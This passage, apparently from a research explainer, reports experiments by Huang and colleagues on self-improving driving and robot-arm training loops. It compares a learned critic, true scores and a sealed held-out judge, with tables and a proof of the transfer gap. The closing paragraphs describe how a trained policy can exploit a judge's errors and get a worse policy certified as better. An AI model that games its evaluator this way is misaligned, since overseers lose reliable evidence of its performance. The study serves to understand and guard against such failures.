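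In the first generation, the reported gain exceeded the sealed gain by 0.095 with the critic's own labels and by 0.045 with true labels. Judge error accounted for 0.070 of the 0.095, leaving about 0.025 for the transfer gap. The critic with true labels approved no new policies. The self-labelled critic approved one in each of its three runs, and all three drove worse in Boston than the policies they replaced.

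True labels therefore halved the discrepancy in the first generation and prevented the bad approvals, but they required scoring a tenth of the frames. The critic was still unreliable in Boston because all the labels came from the training cities. Even before the loop began, the critic's rank correlation with the true score was 0.74 on the loop's frames and 0.40 in Boston. Its picks were 0.010 better than the policy's first choices on the loop's frames and 0.042 worse in Boston.

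After the first generation, both critics mostly underestimated the gains on the loop's own frames. This protected the loop from further bad approvals, but it would also have blocked real improvements.

None of these runs produced a better policy for the judge to reject. With the sealed judge deciding, the program rolled back all 15 new policies. Across all nine runs, the judge rejected 38 of 45 and was undecided on the other seven. The training method itself was evidently poor. When the researchers trained a policy on the path with the highest true score for every frame, so that the critic's mistakes couldn't affect training, the Boston score still fell by between 0.008 and 0.108, depending on the learning rate. The largest fall came at the learning rate used in all of these loops.

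Huang and colleagues also checked whether the sealed judge rejected everything because the test was too strict. They collected 76 pairs of driving policies and measured the difference between the two policies in each pair on the whole Boston pool. The sequential test accepted 11 of the 12 real gains and none of the 59 losses.

### Why a perfect judge inside the loop can still be wrong

The transfer gap would remain even if the critic made no mistakes. Huang and colleagues prove this by comparing two imaginary worlds in which the old and new policies do exactly the same things on the loop's own data. In the first world, the new policy is better everywhere in the sealed pool, and in the second it is worse everywhere. A judge that has only the loop's data must make the same decision in both worlds, or accept with the same probability if it decides randomly. Either decision is wrong in one of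 the worlds.

The proof by Moya and colleagues about training logs has the same form, but here the missing evidence is about conditions the loop never tests.

Such a proof shows what can happen but not how likely it is. On the robot arm tasks, the loop's data and the sealed pool came from the same distribution, and using true success on the loop's own attempts gave the same decision as the sealed judge in 44 of 45 cases. The danger appeared in a driving loop that started from a stronger policy, the published version of DiffusionDrive. The table gives the average change in true score over 15 new policies.

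| Frames used for scoring | Average change |
|---|---|
| The loop's own evaluation frames | +0.053 |
| Other recordings from the training cities | −0.045 |
| Boston | −0.089 |

When Huang and colleagues gave the test perfectly accurate scores on the loop's own frames, it accepted 8 of the 15 policies, although all 15 were worse in Boston. The new city explains only part of the drop, because about 70 per cent of it appeared on other recordings from the same three cities. The loop's evaluation frames weren't in its training data, so the usual precaution of testing on held-back examples didn't prevent this.

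The result comes from only three runs. In the nine runs with the weaker starting policy, the same test with accurate scores accepted none of the 45 new policies. So the self-labelled critic's three bad approvals came from judge error, and a perfect judge inside the loop would have prevented them. The transfer gap was also positive in all of these generations, but it was too small, or the policies were too poor, for the gap alone to cause a wrong decision.

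Predicting when the two judges will disagree is also hard without outside evidence. On the robot arm tasks, the best of 48 warning signals, based on the arm's vertical motion, ranked a generation with a large discrepancy above one without it in 81 per cent of comparisons. Some of that may be luck, since the signal was picked from so many. In driving, the best of 13 signals was right in 67 per cent of comparisons, and even that signal required true scores to compute.

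### When the loop's own data were enough

Huang and colleagues also built a driving loop that was meant to succeed. The starting policy had trained on only 5,000 frames, and in each generation the policy learned to imitate human drivers on 20,000 new ones. They ran the loop three times with each of three deciding judges. Some runs produced identical policies, so there were 32 different new policies. Eleven were the first improvement on the starting policy, and the other 21 built on a policy that had already improved.

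| Deciding judge | First improvements accepted (of 11) | Later policies accepted (of 21) | Final score in Boston |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned critic | 1 | 0 | 0.649 |
| Sealed judge | 11 | 0 | 0.674 |
| True scores on the loop's own frames | 11 | 12 | 0.689 |

The starting policy scored 0.638 in Boston. The critic missed almost every gain, and two of its three runs ended with the starting policy. The sealed judge did much better, but using true scores on the loop's own frames worked better still. In the loop with the stronger starting policy, however, relying on the same kind of scores would have meant approving eight harmful policies.

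This time, the policy's scores on the loop's own frames correctly showed whether it had improved, because the improvements carried over. The policy was learning from new recordings of people driving, and what it learned in Las Vegas also helped in Boston. In the earlier loops, the policy trained largely on selected versions of its own plans, and better scores on the loop's frames didn't mean better driving elsewhere. The scores were accurate in both cases, but the engineers couldn't have told from them whether the improvements would carry over.

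The sealed judge fell behind because the program discarded every policy for which the judge's test was inconclusive. The test had an 80 per cent chance of detecting a gain of about 0.030, but the later policies changed the score by between −0.004 and +0.017, and the results for all 21 were inconclusive. Three consecutive improvements of 0.012 would total 0.036, which the test would probably detect, but the program discards each one before they can add up. Testing only after several rounds might avoid this, at the risk of training longer on a policy that has got worse.

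The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of where the evidence came from, because the version with the loop's own frames also used a different statistical test, applied to the data only once. That test is more sensitive to small gains, which may explain part of the version's lead.

### A sealed judge outside the simulator

Huang and colleagues road-tested two published versions of the driving policy ReCogDrive on a full-size electric van. The version with extra reinforcement learning got further into a left-hand curve in all six blind pairs of drives, by 10.4 metres on average. Neither version completed the route, and the sequential test was still undecided after six pairs. The experiment covered a single training step on one vehicle, not a whole loop.

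The van's sealed judge was a safety driver who intervened when necessary. In the simulations, the judge was a program with access to the true result, which a robot in a real kitchen would not have. For the robot arm tasks, the researchers tried replacing that program with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a vision-language model. It accepted 82 per cent of successes and 24 per cent of failures.

If these rates stayed constant, the substitute would make real gains look smaller. A policy that improved from 60 to 70 per cent success would appear to improve from 58.8 to 64.6 per cent, so the test would need more attempts to confirm the gain. The greater danger is that the rates change with the policy. Suppose success fell from 60 to 55 per cent, but the new policy's failures looked more like successes and the substitute accepted half of them. The measured success rate would rise from 58.8 to 67.6 per cent, and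 the test could certify the worse policy as an improvement. Keeping the judge hidden prevents the policy from training against its mistakes directly, but the policy can still learn to exploit them if the in-loop judge makes the same ones.
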